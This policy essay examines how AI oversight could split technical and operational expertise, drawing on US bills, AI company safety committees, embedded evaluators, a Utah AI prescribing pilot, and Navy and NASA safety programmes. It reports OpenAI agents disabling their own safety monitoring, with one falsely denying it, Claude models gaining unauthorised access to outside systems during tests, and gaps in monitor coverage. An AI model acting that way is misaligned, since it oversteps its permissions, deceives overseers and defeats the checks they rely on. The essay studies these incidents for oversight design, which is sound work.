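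Even so, the episode shows that a separate name and floor can give little protection. By November CAISSI still had its own unit, but it had no permanent head, and its reporting line had apparently changed because someone asked. If a director can lose the job within days, the next one will consider that risk before giving the White House bad news.

The halt in publication may matter more than the new reporting line. An office that can advise but not veto is easier to ignore, and publishing lets it reach Congress, journalists and customers even when its superiors aren't interested. Publishing also brings test results to people who know how organisations use a model. A hospital that never learns that a model does badly with incomplete descriptions of symptoms has no reason to check what its patients are typing. A technical office that works apart from operational experts therefore needs some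 legal protection, such as a fixed term for its head, its own budget line and a duty to publish. Without that protection, it can lose contact with the experts it needs and still be exposed to pressure from the politicians it was supposed to inform independently.

### Three bills and their testers

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on advanced AI that Congress had before it by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the government decides in advance.

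| Bill | Who tests | How the government could stop a release | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model | Government safety standards; limits on how fast companies increase capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | A licence for advanced models |
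| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

All three bills would separate testing from the final decision. Under the SAFE AI Act, public employees would work inside the companies and test models both before staff used them and before public release. They would learn how the companies use their own models, operational knowledge that outside laboratories rarely get. But they would also work closely with the people they were checking, which could make them less independent. The other two bills would give the testing to private organisations, so the regulator would judge evidence it didn't produce.

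The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques a different proposal, but its points apply to all three. It points out that a requirement for government testing before release is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. It also questions whether a private industry of assessors is needed. Because only about five companies develop the most advanced models, it suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently.

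Supporters of private verification answer that technology moves faster than any law. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, argues for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could produce better tests, but if developers choose their own verifiers, it could also reward those who are easiest to satisfy. This risk is greater under the revised FRONTIER Act, which has no binding federal minimum standards.

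None of the bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, creates an office for operational experts. An earlier draft that circulated in June focused on developers and left most deployers outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act did require incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A regulator can learn from incident reports what went wrong, but someone still has to know enough about hospitals or banks to understand why it happened and to notice problems that nobody reported.

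The SAFE AI Act's timing is another weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the Secretary would hold a veto but would probably have to rely on CAISSI, or on the companies, to know when to use it.

### Auditors by 31 December

Meanwhile, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary safety accord on 29 September 2026. The accord had no dates, but on 3 December the president's AI task force and the companies agreed on some. By 31 December, each company is to have both an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models, Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan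 (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

This gives each company an internal and an external check, but the company pays for both. The accord carries no penalties, and ABC News reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. An auditor who finds a serious problem can tell the client, but the accord gives no public body the power to act on the finding.

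Many campaigners wanted more than this. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups had said that audits must be mandatory and independent, and that the government, not the companies, should set the standards. The same month, Senator Adam Schiff, who later introduced the MONITOR Act, welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but said that only a law could make every company accept them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

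### Private verifiers and what they should verify

An independent verification organisation is a licensed private body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises the laws that US states have started to write for such bodies. A law California passed in September 2026 lets organisations earn an official designation by showing expertise and independence, but it doesn't require developers or deployers to use them. Connecticut will try out up to five organisations. Illinois goes furthest and, starting in 2028, will require annual independent audits of large developers' catastrophic risk assessments.

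Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these plans focus on the largest developers and on catastrophes. They want verifiers to examine AI in the settings where people use it. Each finding would cover one version of one system in one setting, so a new version would need a new review, and a finding about one workplace wouldn't automatically apply to another. The verification record would list the permitted uses, the users, the people affected, who has authority over decisions, and how human oversight is supposed to work.

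This design would have a fair chance of catching the fault in the triage assistant. The record would state that a nurse reviews every recommendation, and a verifier would have to ask whether that is true at three in the morning. The hospital would also need a new review if staffing changes altered the oversight. A verifier who has never worked a night shift might still accept an answer that is true only during the day, so the record helps most if the team includes someone who has worked nights.

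The proposal is expensive, and its supporters would apply it only to some uses of AI. Kalkar and colleagues would consider outside verification for a model that screens job applicants but not for the same model drafting emails. They would let lawmakers decide which risks matter. They also argue for using a fund to separate who pays from who evaluates, so that a verifier doesn't have to please its next client.

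Access to developers' information is a harder problem. A hospital or bank that wants to test an AI system in its own setting rarely gets the information it needs from the developer, such as detailed test results. Developers sometimes also restrict the evaluators they choose, or give them very little time. So the people who best see how a system behaves in use can lack facts about its design, even when they are willing to pay for a proper check. Putting operational experts in their own office wouldn't solve this unless the law also gave that office a right to see the developer's results.

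### Doctors checking an AI prescriber in Utah

Utah is trying a smaller and more practical arrangement, a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026 in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Becker's Hospital Review* described the safeguards that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

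The physicians are operational experts, and they start with a veto over every prescription. After 100 patients, they lose the veto and can only find mistakes later. That is a sensible use of a doctor's time, but the early checks may miss rare mistakes. Suppose the system makes a serious mistake with 1 patient in 200, and a physician always recognises it. The chance of seeing at least one such mistake is 39% in the first 100 patients and 92% in the first 500. If the mistake affects only 1 patient in 1,000, those chances fall to 10% and 39%.

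Five hundred patients without a serious mistake would therefore be good evidence against common errors but weak evidence against rare ones. That may be enough for acne creams, because a rare error will seldom do great harm. A state that applied the same schedule to blood thinners would be taking a much larger risk.

The AI also writes the first 100 prescriptions under a doctor's supervision. Once the doctor steps back, the company may become less careful, or patients may learn which answers get them the cream they want. Reviewing a prescription also doesn't show whether the patient's skin improved. The later samples can pick up some of these changes only if the physicians look at outcomes as well as paperwork.

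Technical expertise matters here too. If Nolla Health updates its model after the 500th patient, the earlier checks may no longer apply to the system in use. Somebody who understands the change has to decide whether physicians should go back to approving every prescription. The pilot is a good model for bringing practitioners into oversight, but practitioners who rely on a weekly sample would be slow to discover that an engineer had replaced the system.

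### Two offices, one labour market

Regulatory capture could undo any of these arrangements. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its control of information. Seven mentioned cultural capture through the companies' status. The interviewees worried mostly that regulation would be absent, weak or focused on some goals at the expense of others.

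Seventeen interviews show how experts think influence works, but not how often it changes a decision. A later case fits the experts' most common concern. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than before to block a dangerous model. Lawmakers don't have to use a company's draft, but it gives them a starting point that the company has chosen. Industry influence doesn't always weaken oversight, though. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

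The experts' answers suggest that splitting a regulator does little about agenda-setting if both halves work under a law that industry helped to write. It could do more about information and status if the two offices learn from and admire different people. Technical bodies will struggle to meet that condition, because few organisations outside the leading AI companies train people to evaluate the most advanced models. METR, an outside evaluator, both helps the EU's AI Office with its methods and tests models for developers, and companies have begun to embed evaluators in their own organisations as assessors.

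Two offices that recruit from the same few companies can miss the same faults. Suppose, for illustration, that each office misses 20% of serious faults, and that half of those misses come from an assumption its staff picked up at those companies. If the offices' remaining errors are independent, together they miss about 11% of faults, compared with 4% if all their errors were independent. A third office recruited from the same companies would barely help, because no number of such offices can bring the figure below 10%.

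One reason to prefer a technical office and an operational office to two technical ones is that their staff will probably have different blind spots. Nurses, bank supervisors and police officers rarely come from AI companies, and few of them expect to work there next. Former AI company staff who helped customers install the product may know a good deal about deployment, but they learned it while working for the seller, so the advantage disappears if the operational office fills its posts with them.

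The shortage of evaluators is also a reason not to have two technical offices. Ten evaluators would be better used in one office, with a separate group of practitioners who can see and challenge its findings, than in two offices of five. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society and securing independent funding for AI research. These measures would help whether or not an oversight body separates technical and operational expertise, because they give regulators somewhere else to recruit.

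## How AI companies divide safety decisions and outside review

Since most governments can't stop a release in advance, the company that built a model usually decides whether it is safe enough. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that decision goes through internal experts and senior managers, with some higher-level oversight. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Most specialists in these arrangements are technical experts, although the year's incidents had a lot to do with how the companies ran and monitored their own models.

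### Who can stop a release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gave the first review to a Safety Advisory Group of senior internal staff. The group looked at what a model could do and whether the safeguards were good enough, then sent a recommendation to the company's leadership, which could reject it.

At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee can veto a release. When OpenAI (2024) created the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. Altman left the committee that September, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024). In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI made the committee an independent overseer that could delay a release until managers had dealt with its safety concerns. By September 2026 the committee had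 final authority over releases, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*.

The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so its members don't report to Altman. But under the 2024 arrangement, they heard about a model's safety tests from the managers who wanted to release the model. This weakened the committee's veto, because those managers could choose which evidence to present.

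Anthropic gave the decision to fewer people. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in mid-2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, choose some of its directors, so their power over any single release is indirect. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects complaints, including that the new version drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about the risks.

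The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* named three councils that might have to approve a plan for a model with dangerous abilities. Two dealt with AI safety and responsibility within Google DeepMind, and the third was Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. Trust and safety teams usually handle the abuse of live products, so that council probably had the best chance of bringing operational knowledge into the decision.

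These arrangements separate advisers from decision-makers and, to varying degrees, managers from the people who oversee them. None of them gives operational experts their own office or a veto. The companies do seem to be paying more attention to what happens before a model's public release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the review a model goes through before the company's own staff start using it. Internal use is also a kind of deployment, so someone has to know how it works in practice.

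### The people on OpenAI's committee

Paul Christiano joined the Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, as the OpenAI Foundation confirms on its site. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The table adds him to the four members OpenAI listed in September 2024, some of whom may have left since.

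| Member | Background | Kind of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Technical |
| Paul Christiano | Researcher on AI alignment, adviser to the US evaluation centre | Technical |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder and chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | Technical, with experience of running a public product |
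| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general, former head of the National Security Agency | Operational, in cyber security |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Legal |

This group is more mixed than the outside evaluators discussed below. Nakasone has run an organisation that deals with real attacks, and D'Angelo knows how the public can misuse a website. But nobody on the list made a career in the hospitals, schools or police forces that use AI systems. Such a committee would probably ask good questions about the triage assistant's error rates and who could steal the model, but I'm more doubtful that anyone would ask what the nurses do on the night shift.

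Appointing Christiano strengthened the technical side further. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He is willing to disagree with the company, and Jordan News reports his view that the industry, OpenAI included, isn't on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He is still a senior adviser at the US evaluation centre, but he now recuses himself from everything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The centre, a public body that was already struggling, has therefore lost one of its best-known experts for its main work of testing models.

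In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, an early guide to such committees, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) treated the choice of members as one of five design questions, alongside the board's responsibilities, legal structure, decision rules and resources. They gave companies options to weigh and didn't prescribe one mix of expertise for every board.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

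Outside testing used to happen mostly at the end of development. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that this is too late. Its main example arose much earlier in development, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Apollo Research also points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. These include whether a company's monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to worrying behaviour, neither of which a tester can check with only the finished model.

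In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its internal tools and systems and likened them to examiners who work inside banks. Their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and they have company hardware and workspace, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

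OpenAI followed a month later with four embedded assessors, introduced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the terms he offered were narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

| Reviewer | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
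| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six staff, with access close to that of the company's risk team | No company veto, but narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | Two reports, with redaction of confidential information |
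| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers who analyse the model's internal workings | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | Versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
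| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | Nothing on internal-only models, and redaction of non-public information |

Some assessors are more independent of OpenAI than others. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff Transluce sends. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Goodfire's work looks much like a contractor's, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. That work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't a check on OpenAI in the way a public report would be.

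None of these reviewers can stop a release, so the limits on publication are important, especially the rule on internal-only models. Often only a company's staff can use its newest models, so the public may learn least about the models with the most uncertain risks. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also take disputes about access directly to the committee, which gives the directors a source of information that management doesn't control.

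### What the evaluators aren't allowed to overhear

Evaluators who work in the building ought to hear the casual remarks that expose interface faults, but OpenAI's terms make this harder. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on Apollo Research's approved list approaches its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

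OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to more employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. But assessors need some idea of what a conversation will be about before they can ask for it, and the triage assistant's evaluators had none. An employee who has to go through the company before mentioning a small worry will probably decide it isn't worth the trouble.

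Assessors may find it hard to use what employees tell them. Apollo Research can't publish anything it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI from rumours and give readers some warning that information is missing, but don't tell them what it is.

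All five arrangements rely on technical research organisations. Some of these will study operational subjects. Apollo Research will look at whether models misbehave during internal use, and METR will examine monitoring. Transluce comes closest to bringing operational experience, because it also investigates incidents. But nobody has announced a place for anyone who runs computer networks, handles emergencies or uses the products at work. The evaluators also come from a small circle. METR, for instance, began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. His former colleagues may be excellent critics of OpenAI, but he and they are likely to overlook some of the same problems.

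### The open connection

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released models, which is normal in such tests.

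A network administrator could have caught the open connection by trying to reach an outside address before the test began, which requires only operational expertise. Technical experts are needed to assess what the models did next. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they were doing.

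The missing safeguards and the networking mistake were much more dangerous together. Evaluators can reasonably remove a model's safeguards if the test is sealed off, and a small networking mistake may seem tolerable if the software inside is harmless. It isn't clear whether anyone at Anthropic or its partner knew about both problems, but the fault seems to lie at least partly in how the two companies' work fit together.

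Anthropic's early explanation was one-sided. In a letter to Congress, the company wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and weren't evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this claim, according to a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. A technical reviewer with no stake in the company would have had good reason to object to the claim before the letter was sent.

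Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while staff were compiling records for METR, an outside evaluator. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts and used an AI agent because the company wanted to disclose quickly. Staff discovered that this search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged. It found no further cases as serious as the first four. Having to gather records for an outsider was enough to expose the gap in the company's own search, without any special insight from METR's evaluators.

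### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that in two cases OpenAI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in a "benign" way, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

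An alignment researcher would know that agents sometimes treat an obstacle as part of the task. The staff who use the agents would know what instructions they usually give and which systems the agents can change. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to clear whatever is slowing down a job, and the monitor is one of those things. The instruction looks harmless to the engineer, and the agent's permissions may have looked harmless to whoever granted them months earlier. If OpenAI's cases were anything like this, they were interface faults, and clearer examples than Anthropic's.

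A review before public release would have been a poor way to catch these problems, since they arose in the company's own use of the agents. Having an evaluator and a member of the operations staff review the agents' permissions together would have helped more. The simplest protection is to prevent agents from changing their monitors and to leave those monitors with a team that the agents don't work for. That team would presumably write better alarms if it understood both the agents and their daily work.

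### METR's view of monitoring it couldn't see

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

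The reviewers had seen Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the published report would have formed too favourable an impression, however good their technical judgement.

Anthropic's argument rests partly on claims about its models, such as that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and partly on the claim that its controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved. Evaluators can investigate the models in a laboratory, but to judge the controls they need to know how often alarms go off, which uses the monitors miss, and how the people on duty respond to warnings.

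Suppose a monitor recognises 95% of dangerous actions in tests, but covers only 80% of the places where staff use the model, and staff respond in time to 70% of its warnings. If these figures are independent, the company stops about 53% of dangerous actions. Improving the monitor until it recognises 99% would raise that to only 55%, while extending it to every use would raise it to 67%. An evaluator who saw only the test result would recommend improving the monitor, even though extending its coverage would stop more dangerous actions.

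Gaps in safety coverage can go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, or automated filters, that help protect against chemical and biological misuse. The company then revised its earlier assessment of that risk, ai.rud.is reports. Finding such a gap requires comparing the list of filters with the list of live systems, because more thorough testing of the filters wouldn't reveal where they weren't running.

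Jurkovic and colleagues had no access to such records. They worked only from the internal report, before METR's new arrangement with Anthropic began. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing, so the problem was less censorship than dependence on a summary the company had written. METR had gone somewhat further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR designed that exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of waiting for releases, which suits internal use better. But a reviewer still can't easily tell what a company has left out of the information it supplies.

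### The case for keeping the work in-house

Confidentiality is the reason Anthropic has stated most plainly. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. The concern is reasonable when the subject is how to build AI faster. An in-house team can use all of that evidence without risking its disclosure to other developers.

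However, reviewers with more access may also have more redacted from their reports. METR's lighter review in October had no redactions, while the November assessment, with far better access, lost much of its evidence. METR could still disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and it didn't simply endorse the company's position. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

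Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to verify a company's safety claims the way an auditor checks accounts, and that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on private judgement. On this view, embedding a few trusted evaluators is useful, but the rest of the field still can't check their reasoning.

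In-house teams also have more context. They know why a training run looks odd and whom to ask about it, and they don't need six weeks to get oriented. Context isn't always enough, since METR noted that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. But it does make a mixed in-house team the most likely to spot an interface fault early, provided that the team isn't made up only of alignment researchers, who would have the context of just one profession.

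Of the arguments for internal review, speed involves the most obvious conflict of interest. An internal team can stop a run the same afternoon, while Transluce has to ask OpenAI for any further access. Amodei also argues, in the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, that a company does far more to raise safety standards across the industry if it stays at the frontier. If staff believe this, a delay meant to improve safety can seem to reduce it, and an internal reviewer will find it harder to ask for one. Anthropic's first search for incidents is a small example of the problems haste can cause, even when the aim is good.

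A company could keep most of these advantages and still let someone independent see its operational records. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is already due to receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so it could also receive unredacted monitoring logs and records of how staff responded to alarms. Competitors would learn nothing from that. But the committee would need a member who can tell from a month of alarm records which alarms the night shift had stopped checking.

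## The US Navy and NASA: engineers with authority independent of the programme

Safety reviewers at an AI company usually work for the organisation that wants to release the model. The US Navy had a similar problem with its submarines, so it gave some engineers authority that the managers in charge of budgets and delivery dates couldn't override. NASA tried to copy the idea after it lost a second space shuttle in 2003, and has changed its version since.

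Both organisations mainly separate engineering judgement from the pressure of schedule and cost. This overlaps with the split between technical and operational expertise, because the managers under pressure often run the system too. But a programme manager may also be a fine engineer, and a submarine's crew, who know how it behaves at sea, have strong reason to want strict engineers.

### How SUBSAFE divides a decision

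The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably failed and flooded the engine room. Two months later the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme intended solely to keep water out of submarines and to make sure the crew can get back to the surface if some comes in. A submarine had to stay within limits on depth and manoeuvres until it had passed an independent recertification, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which examined SUBSAFE as a model for NASA.

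Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, testifying to Congress in October 2003, described a separation of powers among three parties. The programme manager is responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule. A technical authority, an engineering office independent of the programme, is responsible for the standards and decides on exceptions to them. A safety and quality assurance office checks that everyone has followed the requirements and that the records prove it.

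Suppose a shipyard discovers that a batch of valves contains a slightly different alloy from the one specified, and that replacing them would take two months. The programme manager can ask for an exception but can't grant one. The technical authority might reject the valves outright, or it might decide that either replacing or reinforcing them would be safe. In the second case, the manager chooses between the two and can take the cheaper one. The safety office then checks the work. Changing a requirement takes approval from both the technical authority and the office that verifies compliance.

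Certification requires what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, which is a statement of fact about a product or service, based on observations, measurements or tests that somebody else can verify. For the valves, it might include a laboratory analysis of the alloy, inspection results for the welds around them, and proof of the welder's qualifications. An engineer's confidence doesn't count, nor does the absence of leaks in similar valves. Whenever workers open a certified system for repairs, they must produce new evidence that they reassembled it properly.

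AI evaluators would find this standard hard to meet. Metallurgists know which alloys survive at depth, but nobody can yet write an equally precise specification for a safe language model. Some of the approach would still apply. A company could demand records showing that its safety monitor was running on every system where staff used a model, and an outsider could check this.

### A good record with several explanations

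Sullivan told Congress that between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men on board. Scorpion didn't have SUBSAFE certification, and no certified submarine has sunk.

The comparison overstates SUBSAFE's benefit, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats. Between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines: Cochino after a battery fire, Stickleback after a collision, and Thresher. Only Thresher suffered the kind of failure that SUBSAFE is designed to prevent. If one such loss were certain to occur at a random time between 1945 and 2026, it would have a 22% chance of falling in the 18 years before SUBSAFE began. The number of lost submarines is therefore weak evidence of SUBSAFE's effect by itself.

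The dates also make it harder to credit the three-way division in particular for the Navy's safety record. According to Sullivan, the Navy made the safety and quality assurance office independent only in 1985, after it had begun to worry about the programme's discipline. By then, it had gone 22 years without losing a certified submarine. However, the new office's audits found discrepancies in certified work, which suggests that standards had slipped by that time.

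SUBSAFE also brought clearer requirements, better records and training based on the Thresher accident. These could have made submarines safer even if the programme manager had kept the final say. But the record does show that independent engineers with a veto can work alongside a large building programme for decades without halting it.

The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, is a more useful example of where to place technical and operational experts. By 2003 the Navy had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Naval Reactors handles research, design, testing, training, maintenance and disposal. The fleet operates the reactors day to day, within limits that an independent division of Naval Reactors sets. Senior headquarters staff regularly take posts in the field to stay familiar with operations. The director serves for at least eight years.

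Naval Reactors comes close to mixing technical and operational expertise in one office, since the people who write its rules have often worked where others apply them. But on safety, its engineers don't answer to managers who have a ship to deliver. An organisation can evidently bring the two kinds of expert together and still protect both from schedule pressure.

### Columbia and the safety staff on the programme's payroll

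A piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its way home about two weeks later, killing all seven astronauts. NASA's safety offices were short of staff at the time, but they had people on the team that assessed the debris, in the room that evaluated problems during the flight, and on the management team. The board that investigated the accident found that they had been largely silent in all three.

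It put much of the blame on funding and reporting lines. NASA's safety offices depended on the shuttle programme for most of their funding, so the programme decided how much safety review to pay for. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official advised the programme on safety, represented both the centre and headquarters at important moments, and ran a supposedly independent review of his own work.

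The programme also controlled the technical requirements and the waivers that allowed the shuttle to fly without meeting them. Of 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, 3,233 had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed for ten years.

Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and each safe landing made it look more like a maintenance problem. After foam struck Columbia, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the crew was in danger without the pictures that might have proved it. Their 40-minute briefing reached the management team as a three-minute item, and emails from other worried engineers didn't reach the team at all.

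The managers were relying on a record of use that was accurate but didn't show what an unusually large piece of foam would do. The technical work was poor too. Boeing engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, although the debris was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Houston, and nobody asked the more experienced California engineers for help. A veto might have got the debris team its pictures, but it wouldn't have corrected the bad estimate.

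NASA had tried separation before. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created one at headquarters, but its head didn't get that authority, and safety staff at the field centres still relied on the programmes for money. Congress's auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA didn't change it.

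The board therefore recommended a stronger arrangement, in which a new technical engineering authority would write the standards, be the only body able to waive them, analyse hazards, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would pay for the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The headquarters safety office would get its own money and direct control over the shuttle's safety staff.

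A task force had proposed a simpler plan in 2002, in which a safety office would hold one of three "keys" needed for a launch. The board agreed that an independent office should be able to stop a flight, but didn't consider the third key a perfect solution. The office would also need to know when to withhold its key, and the shuttle's safety staff had no independent means of doing detailed analysis.

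The board cited the Aerospace Corporation, which verifies rockets for the US Air Force, as evidence that independent checks work. Launches under this system had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Independent checks may not explain the whole gap, because the rockets and customers differed and the Air Force may have been more careful in other ways. Aerospace also follows a rocket from its first design requirements to a review after the flight, so its engineers learn how their earlier judgements turned out.

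### How NASA built its technical authority and then rebuilt it

NASA's first version, in place by 2005, gave authority to individuals. The chief engineer issued warrants to recognised experts, some for whole systems such as the shuttle orbiter and others for engineering disciplines. Warrant holders set the requirements in their areas, approved or refused exceptions, and drew on a network of "trusted agents" across the agency. A central fund paid for this work, and warrant holders were not allowed to report to a programme manager. On questions of human safety, their authority equalled the manager's, and disputes went to headquarters.

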